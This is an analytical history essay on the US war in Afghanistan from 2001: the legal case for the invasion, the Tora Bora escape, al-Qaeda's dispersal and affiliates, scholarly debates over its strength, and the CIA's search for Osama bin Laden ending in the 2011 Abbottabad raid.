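The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are acting in self-defence. The Council never authorised the overthrow of the Taliban. It passed resolutions 1368 and 1373 after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but neither mentions Afghanistan. The first, on 12 September, condemned the attacks and recognised the right of self-defence in general terms. The second, on 28 September, reaffirmed that right and required all states to freeze terrorists' money and deny them safe haven.

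The United States therefore based its case on Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". On 7 October it told the Council that al-Qaeda had carried out such an attack, that the Taliban had made the attack possible by letting the group use Afghanistan as a base, and that the threat continued.

The difficulty was attribution, or whether an attack by al-Qaeda counted as an attack by its host. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state is responsible for an armed group's operations only if it had effective control of them. It also held that giving a group weapons or supplies is not in itself an armed attack. There is no good evidence that the Taliban directed the September 11 plot, so they were not responsible for it under the effective control test.

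Some defenders of the war argue for a lower standard, under which a government becomes responsible if it knowingly keeps sheltering a group after repeated warnings. Others argue that attribution is unnecessary because Article 51 does not specify that the attacker must be a state. The Court's 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank seemed to limit the article to attacks by states, though several judges disagreed.

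Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, and overthrowing a government goes well beyond destroying camps. The best argument for overthrowing the Taliban was that their army protected al-Qaeda and years of milder pressure had failed. Few governments objected in 2001, and NATO treated the September 11 attacks as an attack on all its members.

Since then the United States and several other countries have claimed a right to strike a group inside another state without that state's consent if the host is "unwilling or unable" to deal with it. The Obama administration used this argument for its strikes on the Islamic State in Syria in 2014. In 2012 the legal scholar Ashley Deeks proposed limiting the doctrine by requiring an attacking state to first seek the host's consent, ask it to act, give it reasonable time and assess whether it can. Critics answer that the attacker still judges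 the host, that powerful states will use the doctrine against weak ones, and that too few governments have accepted it to make it law. A host that is merely unable to evict a group may have done nothing wrong, so the doctrine supports striking the group much better than it supports removing the government.

### The campaign, October to December 2001

The United States planned to let Afghans do most of the ground fighting. Defense Secretary Rumsfeld feared that a large American force would provoke a backlash and an insurgency, and officials wanted to avoid looking like the Soviet occupiers of the 1980s. The Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress set up to study the whole war, learned in interviews that planning for Iraq was already under way on September 11 and that concern about Iraq also affected the size of the first deployment (*Second Interim Report*, 2025).

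| Date in 2001 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 September | A CIA team flies into the Panjshir Valley, held by the Northern Alliance, with $3 million in cash |
| 7 October | Bombing begins |
| 19 October | The first Army Special Forces teams join Afghan commanders in the north |
| 9–10 November | The Northern Alliance takes Mazar-i-Sharif |
| 12–13 November | The Taliban lose Herat and abandon Kabul |
| Late November | Kunduz surrenders; more than 1,000 Marines set up a base near Kandahar |
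| 7 December | The Taliban abandon Kandahar, their last city |

The first weeks of bombing achieved little, since the Taliban had few fixed targets worth hitting. This changed once the Special Forces teams, each of about a dozen men, reached the front lines. They used lasers and satellite positioning to guide aircraft onto trenches and vehicles while their Afghan allies attacked. The Taliban could not hold their lines against a ground attack without gathering in one place, where aircraft could hit them. CIA money also helped persuade some commanders to change sides. Mazar-i-Sharif fell about five weeks after the bombing began, and the other northern cities soon followed. In the south the Americans backed Pashtun leaders, including Hamid Karzai, who advanced on Kandahar from the north.

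Bob Woodward's *Bush at War* (2002) reports about 110 CIA officers and 316 Special Forces soldiers on the ground and puts the CIA's cash payments at $70 million, although the air war and the wider deployment cost far more. General Tommy Franks, the campaign's commander, capped American troops in the country at 10,000. The Taliban lost their last city two months after the bombing began, and Americans suffered only 30 casualties in the campaign's first five months.

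### Tora Bora

Bin Laden retreated to Tora Bora with the largest group of al-Qaeda fighters assembled during the war. Tora Bora is an area of about six miles by six miles in the White Mountains, a few miles from Pakistan, with peaks of up to 14,000 feet. Bin Laden had fortified its caves during the war against the Soviets and knew the smugglers' trails across the border. Estimates of his force ranged from 500 to 3,000 men, with most around 1,000.

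The fullest public account of the battle is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Tora Bora Revisited* (2009). Fewer than 100 American commandos and CIA officers took part. Their senior military officer, who uses the pen name Dalton Fury, had 40 men from Delta Force, an elite army unit. The CIA had hired about 2,000 Afghan militiamen under two minor warlords, Hazarat Ali and Haji Zaman Ghamsharik, who distrusted each other. Pakistan's Frontier Corps, a loosely organised border force, was supposed to close the escape routes.

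The Americans had good intelligence. A CIA officer took a working radio from a dead al-Qaeda fighter, and a specialist who had studied bin Laden's voice for seven years recognised it over the radio. The CIA also gave simple positioning devices to villagers who carried food up the mountain, and told them to press a button wherever they saw fighters or weapons. Targeting officers passed the coordinates to the bombers.

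Aircraft made as many as 100 strikes a day, and on 9 December a cargo plane dropped a 15,000-pound bomb. The next day two American soldiers got close enough to al-Qaeda's positions to direct strikes for 17 hours, and the Afghan militia captured important ground. But the militia went back down the mountain every night, so the Americans could not hold that ground.

On 11 December Ghamsharik said that al-Qaeda wanted to surrender and needed a 12-hour ceasefire. Franks's headquarters refused to back one, but those on the ground reluctantly paused the bombing overnight. Nobody surrendered, and as many as 800 fighters may have escaped. Bin Laden stayed and wrote his will on 14 December. About two days later he and his bodyguards crossed into Pakistan on foot and horseback, with help from Afghans and Pakistanis they had paid in advance. When Ali declared victory on 17 December, his men had about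 20 prisoners.

Several people had warned that this would happen. In late November Henry Crumpton, who ran the CIA's Afghan campaign, asked Franks to send the Marines from Kandahar to block the passes, and told Bush that the Afghan militias were not up to the job. Gary Berntsen, the senior CIA officer in Afghanistan, asked for 800 Army Rangers. Fury wanted to cross the mountains from the Pakistani side with oxygen and attack bin Laden from behind, or drop landmines on the passes. His superiors turned down both ideas, and Franks sent neither the Marines nor the Rangers.

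Franks's main defence is that nobody knew whether bin Laden was at Tora Bora. He wrote in 2004 that some reports put bin Laden in Pakistan or Kashmir, and in his memoirs he added that a large American assault would have contradicted the strategy to "tread lightly", according to EBSCO's *Battle of Tora Bora (2001)*. His deputy, Lieutenant General Michael DeLong, wrote in a memoir that bin Laden was definitely there. Two months after the memoir came out, during the 2004 election campaign, DeLong wrote that bin Laden might never have been there. The evidence now strongly favours DeLong's memoir. The official history of the Special Operations Command places bin Laden at Tora Bora on several days between 9 and 14 December, and in 2003 bin Laden described surviving the bombing there.

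The stronger defence is practical. Franks told Crumpton that moving enough troops would take weeks and that bin Laden might disappear in the meantime. DeLong said that American commanders lacked helicopters and medical support, did not want their troops fighting there before Karzai took power, and faced hostile local tribes. He told the committee's staff that a stable country had mattered more at the time than catching bin Laden.

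The Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff thought a "block and sweep" had been possible, with one force attacking from the north while another closed the routes to Pakistan. They drew on an analysis by the political scientist Peter Krause, who proposed about 500 troops for the first assault and 1,500 for the blocking force. Besides the Marines, about 1,000 soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division were in Uzbekistan and at Bagram, a short helicopter flight away. Commanders estimated that moving 1,000 to 3,000 troops would take several hundred helicopter flights over a week or more.

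On those figures, there was barely enough time. Bin Laden was probably at Tora Bora from late November to mid-December, so a blocking force approved when Crumpton asked might have been in place before bin Laden left, but one approved a week later might not have been. Bad weather or al-Qaeda fire at the landing zones could also have delayed it. Fury, who wanted to attack, told the staff that bin Laden would probably have fled earlier if he had heard that American troops were surrounding him. Sending the troops would have improved the odds of catching him but not guaranteed it, and some of them would probably have died.

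The committee's account is also partisan. Its Democratic staff wrote it under John Kerry, who had attacked Bush over Tora Bora while running against him in the 2004 election. Franks declined to answer their questions, and his reasoning at the time is still partly hidden. As of August 2026, the government had yet to hand over records including his wartime notebooks and other early planning documents, according to the Afghanistan War Commission's *Interim Report 2026* (2026). The commission now expects to publish its final report in August 2027.

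### What counted as success in December 2001

By the end of 2001 al-Qaeda had lost its camps and the protection of a government, and the Taliban had lost every city. Davis argues that the United States had met its original aims by the summer of 2002 and should then have withdrawn. If the aim was to stop al-Qaeda from using the camps, he has a strong case. But bin Laden, Omar and hundreds of trained fighters were still alive, many of them just across the border in Pakistan, where the Taliban could regroup for the later insurgency.

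The political settlement had a similar gap, because the Taliban had no seat at the talks that produced it. From 27 November to 5 December, the UN brought four Afghan groups together near Bonn, Germany: the Northern Alliance, supporters of the former king, and two smaller groups of exiles. They agreed on an interim government under Karzai, to be followed by a traditional grand assembly within six months, a new constitution and elections. The Taliban still held Kandahar during the talks.

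Inviting the Taliban to Bonn would have been hard. The Northern Alliance had fought them for years and had just won, and the United States treated the Taliban and al-Qaeda as a single enemy. But the Taliban could be dealt with outside Bonn. In early December their leaders negotiated with Karzai over the surrender of Kandahar and reportedly asked that Omar be allowed to live there "in dignity". Rumsfeld publicly rejected any such arrangement. The city changed hands anyway, but Omar got away and no agreement bound the Taliban's leaders to stay out of the war.

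Nobody can know whether the Taliban would have kept an agreement. Some might have gone home, and others might have used an amnesty to reorganise. Lakhdar Brahimi, the UN envoy who chaired the Bonn talks, later said that the UN should have reached out to the Taliban soon afterwards, while they were still weak.

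## Pursuing al-Qaeda after it scattered

Al-Qaeda was small when it lost Afghanistan. The former FBI agent Ali Soufan estimated that it had about 400 men under arms in September 2001, three quarters of them in Afghanistan, in his preface to Clarke and Broekaert's *25 Years After 9/11* (2026), a collection of essays on the jihadist movement. Most of the leaders survived the bombing and the fighting at Tora Bora. Police and intelligence officers then did much of the work of finding them, in countries where the United States was not at war.

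### Where they went

Many of the leaders first went to Pakistan's big cities, where they had telephones, safehouses and millions of people to hide among. But the police had informers there, and American agencies could intercept calls. Pakistani officers working with the Americans caught Abu Zubaydah, who had arranged travel to the Afghan camps, in Faisalabad in March 2002. They caught Ramzi Binalshibh in Karachi that September and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed in Rawalpindi in March 2003. A judge has ordered Mohammed to stand trial at Guantanamo Bay in June 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *What's happened to Al Qaeda in the 25 years since 9/11?* (2026).

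Others went to the tribal areas, a mountainous strip along the Afghan border that Pakistan governed only loosely. By July 2007, less than six years after al-Qaeda lost Afghanistan, American intelligence agencies believed that it had a safe haven there, along with its top leadership and the lieutenants it needed to organise an attack on the United States.

A third group went to Iran. It included several of bin Laden's relatives and Saif al-Adl, an Egyptian who is now al-Qaeda's de facto leader. In 2003 Iran rounded up many of these men and kept them in custody or under house arrest, apparently to trade them or to discourage al-Qaeda from attacking Iran. They could do little for al-Qaeda in detention, but the Americans couldn't reach them. Clarke and Broekaert write that Iran has offered Adl safe haven for many years, which is too simple a description of the early years.

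Some members went home. Saudis who had trained in Afghanistan bombed housing compounds in Riyadh in May 2003, and the crackdown that followed drove surviving militants into Yemen. Nasir al-Wuhayshi, once bin Laden's secretary, escaped from a Yemeni prison in 2006 and later led al-Qaeda's branch there. In November 2002, a small cell of veterans in Kenya attacked a hotel in Mombasa and fired two missiles at an airliner but missed.

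### What al-Qaeda lost and what it kept

Without the camps, al-Qaeda could no longer train or pick recruits in large numbers, and its leaders could not meet openly. Bin Laden came to rely on couriers carrying letters and memory sticks, so asking a question and getting an answer could take months.

Al-Qaeda kept its name, some of its donors and enough experienced men to teach a few visitors at a time in a rented house. Many of the most important visitors were British. Their passports let them travel easily, and having family in Pakistan gave them an innocent reason to go there.

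### How affiliation works

An affiliate joins al-Qaeda when its leader swears *bay'ah*, a religiously binding oath of loyalty, to al-Qaeda's leader. Al-Qaeda had worked with other groups before 2001, but the political scientist Tricia Bacon, in *A Changing Threat*, dates this arrangement to the aftermath of the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. The oath is personal, so when an affiliate's leader dies, his successor has to renew it. Al-Qaeda has not declared a leader since Ayman al-Zawahiri's death in 2022, so successors have had no formal way to renew it. When the Yemeni branch changed leaders in 2024, it did not publicly renew its pledge.

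| Region | Affiliate | Date of joining | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Al-Qaeda in Iraq | 2004 | Abu Musab al-Zarqawi's existing group |
| North Africa | Al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb | 2006–2007 | An Algerian insurgent group |
| Yemen | Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP) | 2009 | Merger of the Yemeni and Saudi branches |
| Somalia | Al-Shabaab | Privately around 2010, publicly in 2012 | A Somali insurgent group |
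| South Asia | Al-Qaeda in the Indian Subcontinent | 2014 | Set up by core al-Qaeda |
| Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara | Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM) | 2017 | Merger of groups already fighting in Mali |

An affiliate gets al-Qaeda's famous name, which helps it recruit and raise money, and it sometimes gets advice or trainers. Core al-Qaeda can count the affiliate's attacks as its own successes. The core at first expected to support weaker partners, but by the time bin Laden died it was asking them for money. Zawahiri asked Zarqawi for about $100,000 in a 2005 letter that American forces captured. The affiliates no longer need the core's money. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, puts al-Shabaab's revenue at more than $100 million a year, at least three times what the CIA thought al-Qaeda spent annually before 2001.

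Al-Qaeda could do little to an affiliate that ignored it. In the same letter, Zawahiri urged Zarqawi to stop killing Shia civilians and filming the slaughter of hostages, because it was losing them support. Zarqawi kept attacking the Shia. An American air strike killed him in June 2006, and that October his successors declared an "Islamic State of Iraq" without asking al-Qaeda's leaders.

By 2010 this group had lost most of its ground to American troops and the Sunni tribes who had turned against it. Its new leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, sent men into Syria when civil war began there, and they founded the Nusra Front. In April 2013 he announced that Nusra was part of his own organisation. Nusra's leader refused and pledged allegiance directly to Zawahiri, who told Baghdadi to go back to Iraq. Baghdadi refused, and al-Qaeda disowned him in February 2014. That June he captured Mosul, Iraq's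 second-largest city, and proclaimed himself caliph, the ruler of all Muslims. Nusra later left al-Qaeda. Its successor, Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, took power in Syria in late 2024.

Al-Qaeda had lost its two strongest Arab branches, one to a rival and the other because that branch put local goals first. Using affiliates had let al-Qaeda spread without sending many people to new places, but it had no territory or army of its own to use in disciplining a branch that had both.

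### Who directed the attacks of 2002 to 2006

| Attack | People killed | Who carried it out | Core al-Qaeda's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bali nightclubs, October 2002 | 202 | Jemaah Islamiah | Paid, but did not direct |
| Madrid trains, March 2004 | More than 190 | A local network, mostly North Africans | Disputed |
| London trains and a bus, July 2005 | 52 | Four British men | Trained at least two and advised them |
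| Airliners leaving London, foiled in August 2006 | None | A British cell | Directed from Pakistan |

Jemaah Islamiah already had its own organisation and bomb makers in Southeast Asia. About $30,000 reached the Bali bombers through Hambali, an Indonesian member of the group who also worked with Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. The bombers chose the nightclubs themselves.

The Madrid attack is the hardest to attribute. A Spanish court convicted members of the network in 2007 without finding that al-Qaeda's leaders had ordered the attack. The Spanish scholar Fernando Reinares later argued that the leaders had approved it, based on a connection through Amer Azizi, who had lived in Madrid, fled to Pakistan and worked under al-Qaeda's head of foreign operations. Azizi's contacts make some involvement by the leaders likely, but they do not show who had the idea or whether the bombers would have gone ahead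 alone.

The evidence is better for the London bombings. Mohammad Sidique Khan and Shehzad Tanweer spent the winter before the attack in Pakistan, and al-Qaeda's media arm later released their farewell videos. In 2011 German police found al-Qaeda files on a suspect in Berlin. One file, a report attributed to Rashid Rauf, a British organiser in Pakistan, described how he had arranged the men's training and stayed in contact with them afterwards. The report may exaggerate Rauf's importance, since he had reason to impress his superiors, but it fits the men's known travel.

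Rauf also helped run the 2006 plot from Pakistan. The plotters planned to carry liquid explosives in soft-drink bottles onto at least seven flights to North America, and could have killed well over a thousand people. British police were already watching the cell and arrested its members soon after Pakistan detained Rauf.

The London bombings were the last deadly attack in the West that clearly involved core al-Qaeda. The group also trained Najibullah Zazi and told him to attack the United States, but the FBI stopped him in September 2009. Three months later the Yemeni branch nearly destroyed an airliner over Detroit with a bomb in a passenger's underwear, and from then on the branch was the main source of al-Qaeda plots against the West.

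### Hoffman and Sageman

In 2008 two terrorism scholars argued over how much al-Qaeda's leaders still directed terrorist attacks. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, had collected information on more than 500 jihadists. He argued in *Leaderless Jihad* that the main threat to the West now came from "bunches of guys", groups of friends who became radical together, found encouragement online and organised their own attacks. Bruce Hoffman of Georgetown University replied in a harsh Foreign Affairs review, *The Myth of Grass-Roots Terrorism* (Hoffman, 2008), that al-Qaeda had rebuilt its command in Pakistan and was again planning major attacks from there.

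Hoffman relied on the 2007 American intelligence estimate and on a 2006 speech by Eliza Manningham-Buller, then head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. She said MI5 knew of nearly 30 plots, many linked to al-Qaeda in Pakistan, which was training and guiding British recruits on a growing scale. Sageman replied that Hoffman had caricatured his argument, which was that al-Qaeda's leaders were still plotting but security measures had contained them. He preferred court records to official summaries because defendants can challenge the government's claims in court. Hoffman pointed out that Sageman had not published the data behind his new book, so nobody could check it.

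Sageman and Hoffman agreed on more than their quarrel suggested. Jihadica's *Smackdown! Sageman vs. Hoffman* noted at the time that both accepted that some cells formed without al-Qaeda and that its leaders were alive in Pakistan. Their disagreement still mattered for spending. In *The Future of Terrorism*, the American justice official John Picarelli wrote in 2009 that police should put their effort into sharing intelligence about people who trained abroad if Hoffman was right, and into community outreach if Sageman was right.

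Hoffman was more accurate about Britain in 2005 and 2006, where the most dangerous plots ran through Pakistan. A count of all plots would favour Sageman, since self-starting cells were common, but most of those cells were less capable. Sageman's description fits later years better, and Clarke and Broekaert report far more inspired plots than directed ones today. He could still have been wrong about 2008, because al-Qaeda's command may have weakened only later.

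### The letters from Abbottabad

When American commandos killed bin Laden in Abbottabad in May 2011, they took his computers and papers, which let outsiders test the argument against al-Qaeda's own correspondence. American officials at first described the house as an active command centre.

Nelly Lahoud, a scholar who reads the letters in Arabic, reached a different conclusion. In 2012 she and colleagues at West Point published *Letters from Abbottabad*, based on the first 17 documents the government released, dated from 2006 to 2011. They found that bin Laden was frustrated with affiliates he could not control and worried that their killing of Muslims was ruining al-Qaeda's reputation. When al-Shabaab wanted to join openly, he told it to keep the relationship secret.

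Lahoud went further in *The Bin Laden Papers* (2022), written after the CIA had released hundreds of thousands of files, arguing that the fall of the Taliban had shattered al-Qaeda. Bin Laden lost contact with his followers for about three years, and when he reached them again in 2004, they told him how weak the organisation had become. He kept planning spectacular attacks, including strikes on oil tankers, that they had no means of carrying out.

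Her critics think she underestimates bin Laden. Thomas Joscelyn of the Long War Journal, an American website that tracks jihadist groups, objected in 2012 that 17 documents were a tiny and possibly unrepresentative selection. As more came out, he argued that they showed bin Laden managing a worldwide network. Some letters support this. Bin Laden discussed appointments in the affiliates, and when the Yemeni branch suggested promoting the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki to lead it, he asked for a biography and kept the existing leader. In 2015 American prosecutors used papers from the house to help convict Abid Naseer, who had planned to bomb a shopping centre in Manchester. In one letter, a lieutenant told bin Laden about men sent to carry out attacks in Britain and Russia.

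Much of the disagreement comes from treating orders and results as the same thing. Bin Laden gave many orders, which is evidence that al-Qaeda had not become leaderless, but few of the attacks he wanted took place, and that counts against the idea that it was again as dangerous as in 2001. Lahoud's account of the early years also has to allow for the London bombings, which show that a small organisation can be weak overall and still produce one deadly team. A few men in Pakistan trained the attackers without needing much help from bin Laden.

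### Where al-Qaeda is now

ACLED, a non-profit organisation that records political violence worldwide, published an assessment of al-Qaeda's network in September 2026. According to the Afghan news agency Khaama Press, the assessment identifies the Sahel and Somalia as the most active centres of al-Qaeda violence. Al-Shabaab accounted for nearly half of all violence involving al-Qaeda affiliates recorded in 2026. ACLED found that in Afghanistan al-Qaeda mostly provides training, logistics and advice to allied groups, including the TTP, and no longer directs international attacks from there.

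Violent incidents involving jihadist groups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger rose from 63 in 2016 to 2,845 in 2025, according to ACLED counts cited in Formosa Deportiva's *Al-Qaida and IS-linked violence in Africas Sahel belt*. These figures include the Islamic State's local branch as well as JNIM. In April 2026 JNIM and a separatist ally attacked several Malian cities at once and killed the defence minister. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies estimates that Somalia has averaged about 7,350 deaths a year linked to militant Islamist groups since 2023, more than twice the toll of September 11.

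Analysts disagree about how much al-Qaeda's central leaders still matter. The UN Monitoring Team is an expert body that reports to the Security Council, mostly using information from member states. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) described the leaders as cohesive but isolated, and still hoping to carry out a "spectacular" attack abroad. The team thought the Yemeni branch was increasingly taking over leadership of the network, and by August it was calling the central leadership marginalised. Bill Roggio and Edmund Fitton-Brown, a former head of the team, disputed this in *UN report* (2026), a podcast from FDD, an American think tank that favours a harder line against jihadist groups. They argued partly that a ransom of about $50 million had strengthened al-Qaeda's network. The Monitoring Team had reported that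 the ransom went to JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, so it is better evidence of that affiliate's wealth than of the central leadership's strength.

### Moved, shrank or changed targets

A terrorist threat can move, shrink or change targets. It has moved if the same people resume the same work somewhere else, shrunk if they can do less of that work anywhere, and changed targets if the group is at least as strong as before but now fights local enemies. People often combine these three outcomes when they say that the al-Qaeda threat has moved from Afghanistan to Africa since 2001.

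The careers of individual members are the best indicator of movement. Core leaders moved to Pakistan's tribal areas and resumed training men for attacks on the West, and Wuhayshi carried al-Qaeda's experience to Yemen. In the Sahel, by contrast, militants driven south from Algeria took root and built ties with local armed groups, as Zhang explains in *The global geography of terrorism is shifting*, and most of the fighters since then have been local. Bacon makes the same point about sub-Saharan Africa as a whole, where outsiders once brought in the violence and local people now sustain it, so little of the growth there can be displacement from Afghanistan.

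Counting foiled plots as well as successful ones, and asking who trained the plotters, helps show whether the threat to distant countries has shrunk. If attacks fall but serious plots do not, the police have improved and the group may be as capable as ever. The number of plots al-Qaeda directs seems to have fallen along with its attacks. Bacon notes that more than a decade has passed since the last significant attack in Europe associated with al-Qaeda. Another useful sign is how quickly a group replaces planners who are killed or captured, though outsiders often learn this only after the next plot.

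A change of targets would appear in how a group uses its fighters and money. JNIM blockades Mali's capital and al-Shabaab fights for Somali towns. Ulf Laessing, an analyst at the Konrad Adenauer Foundation in Germany, says that nobody in the Sahel has planned an attack on Europe or the United States. That may be too strong, because *Jihadist groups pose a growing and expanding threat in Africa* (Adah, 2026) reports that foreign intelligence services have uncovered plots linked to the Islamic State's Sahel branch. Still, al-Qaeda's two big African affiliates clearly spend most of their effort on local wars.

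The number of fighters is a bad guide to whether the pursuit has worked. Soufan contrasts al-Qaeda's 400 men in 2001 with an American estimate of 15,000 to 28,000 today. But the new figure evidently includes the affiliates' insurgent armies, while the old one left out the Taliban and the other groups that shared the Afghan camps. Most of the additional fighters joined to fight a government near their homes. Death counts have a similar problem, since deaths in Somalia and Mali have risen while deaths from al-Qaeda attacks in the West have fallen to almost none.

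Core al-Qaeda moved to Pakistan and later shrank, while its name spread to groups with mainly local targets. Those groups can turn to targets abroad, and an attack there takes few people. In 2024 a New York jury convicted Cholo Abdi Abdullah, a Kenyan whom al-Shabaab had sent to flight school in the Philippines. He had qualified for a commercial pilot's licence and was researching how to hijack an airliner and crash it into an American skyscraper.

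## Finding Osama bin Laden

After bin Laden crossed into Pakistan in December 2001, American agencies lost him for nearly nine years. They were good at intercepting calls and tracing phones, but bin Laden used neither a telephone nor the internet. A $25 million reward for information did not lead to him either.

Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, writes in Brookings' *Pakistan’s Osama bin Laden Report* that Pakistan's official inquiry traced bin Laden to Kohat, near Peshawar, then to the Swat Valley in the north and then to Haripur. In August 2005 he settled in Abbottabad, about 30 miles north of Islamabad, in a house his helpers had built for him. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed had visited him in Swat. After Mohammed's arrest in March 2003, bin Laden stopped meeting any al-Qaeda members except his two bodyguards, as Bergen (2013) reports from the same inquiry. Prisoners captured after that could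 therefore say little about where he was.

In late 2005 the CIA closed the unit it had set up to find bin Laden and moved its staff to other teams. Peter Bergen's book *Manhunt* (2012) describes a paper from that year in which a CIA analyst listed four ways to find him: through his couriers, his family, his contacts with other leaders, or the recordings he sent to the media. The CIA eventually found him through the couriers. Bin Laden could give up telephones, but to keep leading al-Qaeda he needed someone to carry his letters, and that person had to travel and sometimes make a call.

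### The courier and the house

The courier, who called himself Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti, was also one of the two bodyguards. He was a Pakistani Pashtun who had grown up in Kuwait and spoke Arabic and Pashto. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report and the CIA's reply disagree about whether coercive interrogation of prisoners helped identify him. The CIA took years to connect his alias to his real name and then find his phone.

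In 2010 the courier told a caller that he was "with the same people as before". Analysts took this to mean he was working for al-Qaeda again, though a former member who was just back with old friends might have said the same. That summer the CIA followed him to a three-storey house in Abbottabad, less than a mile from Pakistan's main military academy.

An 18-foot wall topped with barbed wire surrounded the house, and other walls and screens blocked the view from outside. It had no telephone or internet connection. The CIA watched it by satellite and from a house nearby, and saw a man who walked in the garden but never left. Nobody got a clear picture of his face. Most of what the CIA saw would also have fitted another senior terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

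### Deciding without proof

President Obama's advisers gave him very different odds that bin Laden was in the house. Friedman and Zeckhauser took the figures from journalists' accounts of a March 2011 meeting in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014). The leader of the CIA team said 95%, Michael Morell, another senior CIA official, said 60%, and most of the others said about 80%. The lowest figure, 30% or 40%, came from a "red team" of analysts whose job was to find weaknesses in the case. Obama complained that the numbers gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and settled on about 50/50.

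Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that for someone choosing what to do now, a range of probabilities can always be reduced to a single number. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally believable, the chance is their average, 69%. They would give the red team's 40% less weight because the team had orders to be sceptical. But some people suspected that the CIA team leader, who said 95%, was seeing what he hoped to see. Dropping both estimates leaves 60% and 80%, which average 70%, almost the same as before.

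Averaging the advisers' figures works only if they have seen the same evidence. If each knew something the others didn't, the combined evidence might justify a figure higher or lower than any of theirs. These advisers had mostly seen the same material. Morell attributed their differences to past experience, which in his case included the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons programmes.

Whether the difference between 50% and 69% mattered depended on the stakes. If *B* is the value of getting bin Laden, *C* is the harm from raiding the wrong house, and *p* is the probability that he was there, then a raid beats doing nothing when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). This ignores the risk that a raid fails with him inside. If *B* and *C* are equal, the threshold is 50%, which was Obama's estimate. If *B* is twice *C*, the threshold falls to 33%,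 and nearly all of the advisers' estimates are above it.

Obama could also wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser think advisers should say how far an estimate might move if the president waits, and illustrate this with invented cases in which the estimate starts at 70%. In one, another month has an even chance of settling the question. In another, the estimate can only move to 60% or 80%, so waiting is worth little. They suggest that by April 2011 the CIA may have used nearly every means of learning about the house. Meanwhile, the risk that bin Laden would notice the surveillance kept growing.

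| Option | Main attraction | If bin Laden was not there | What could go wrong if he was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing the compound | No American troops on the ground | Dead families in a friendly country's garrison town | Many dead children, and perhaps no body to prove he had died |
| A small missile from a drone, aimed at the man in the garden | Few bystanders at risk | A dead stranger | A miss, after which he would disappear again |
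| A helicopter raid | A body, and any papers in the house | A violation of Pakistan's territory for nothing | Americans dead or captured, or a battle with Pakistani troops |
| Waiting | Possibly better evidence | Little harm | A leak or a careless watcher might scare him away |

The bombing plan called for about thirty 2,000-pound bombs. Three of bin Laden's wives, eight of his children and five of his grandchildren lived with him, so the bombing would probably have killed most of his family. Vice President Joe Biden advised waiting, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates at first preferred the drone. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, Kay recalls a discouraging precedent for the raid, a failed mission to rescue American hostages from Tehran that may have kept President Carter from winning a second term.

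Obama chose the raid, which put American troops at the most risk but was the only form of attack sure to show whether bin Laden was in the compound. He did not tell Pakistan, because a warning might have reached bin Laden. The "unwilling or unable" test that Ashley Deeks proposed a year later would normally have required the United States to ask Pakistan to act first, which could have given bin Laden the chance to escape.

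### The raid of 2 May 2011

Two Black Hawk helicopters carried 23 Navy SEALs, an interpreter and a dog from Jalalabad, with larger Chinooks in support. Major Amir Aziz, a Pakistani officer who lived nearby, later testified that he heard helicopters at about half past midnight and saw one land inside the compound, according to Dawn's *Excerpts from Abbottabad Commission report* (2013). One of the Black Hawks crash-landed, but nobody aboard was seriously hurt. The SEALs killed bin Laden on the top floor. They also killed one of his sons, the courier, the courier's brother and the brother's wife. They left after about 40 minutes with bin Laden's body and papers from the compound, before Pakistani forces reacted.

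The raid found bin Laden, but that does not prove that the team leader's 95% was the best estimate. If Morell's 60% had been right, the raid would still have been more likely than not to find him.

### How he lived there undetected

Pakistan appointed a four-man commission under a former Supreme Court judge to explain how bin Laden had lived in the country for nine years. The commission interviewed more than 200 people, including members of bin Laden's family. The government kept the 336-page report secret until Al Jazeera published a leaked copy in July 2013.

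Bin Laden's precautions were fairly simple. His helpers bought the property under a false name and ignored the legal requirement to complete the sale in person. They installed four gas and four electricity meters so no single bill would look too large for the household. When his youngest wife gave birth in hospital, they told staff she was deaf and mute so nobody would question her. Outdoors he wore a cowboy hat and walked under a grape arbour to hide from aircraft, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Osama bin Laden's life in Pakistan*. A traffic policeman once stopped his car for speeding, but his guard quickly settled the matter.

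The commission blamed "collective failure" by the army and intelligence services and found no evidence that their leaders knew where bin Laden was. KVNF's *Pakistan collective failure allowed bin Laden to hide* (2013) reports that it did not rule out "plausibly deniable" help from someone outside the formal intelligence structure. DW's *Pakistan's bin Laden failures* (2013) reports that it also criticised the authorities for not noticing the CIA's work in Abbottabad before the raid.

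Incompetence is a more plausible explanation for Pakistan's failure to find bin Laden than it first sounds. Carnegie Endowment (2013) points out that fewer than 10% of Pakistanis paid taxes and that false identity cards and electricity fraud were common, so these irregularities would hardly have drawn attention to the house. The walls, the lack of a telephone and the near-total absence of visitors were stranger, and the commission could not understand how everyone had missed them for six years. Phone numbers from the house suggest that the courier was in touch with Harkat ul-Mujahideen, a militant group that Pakistani intelligence had helped create in the 1980s. Official help could plausibly have come through the group, but the courier's contact with it does not show that any officer knew about bin Laden. The captured letters that the US government has released contain no clear sign of official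 help.

### The damage in Pakistan

The raid humiliated Pakistan's army, which had neither found bin Laden nor stopped foreign troops from flying in. Pakistan sent home most of the American soldiers training its forces, and in July the United States held back about $800 million in military aid. Relations were already bad before the raid, partly because a CIA contractor had shot two men dead in Lahore that January. They worsened in November, when American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border post and Pakistan closed NATO's supply routes into Afghanistan for seven months.

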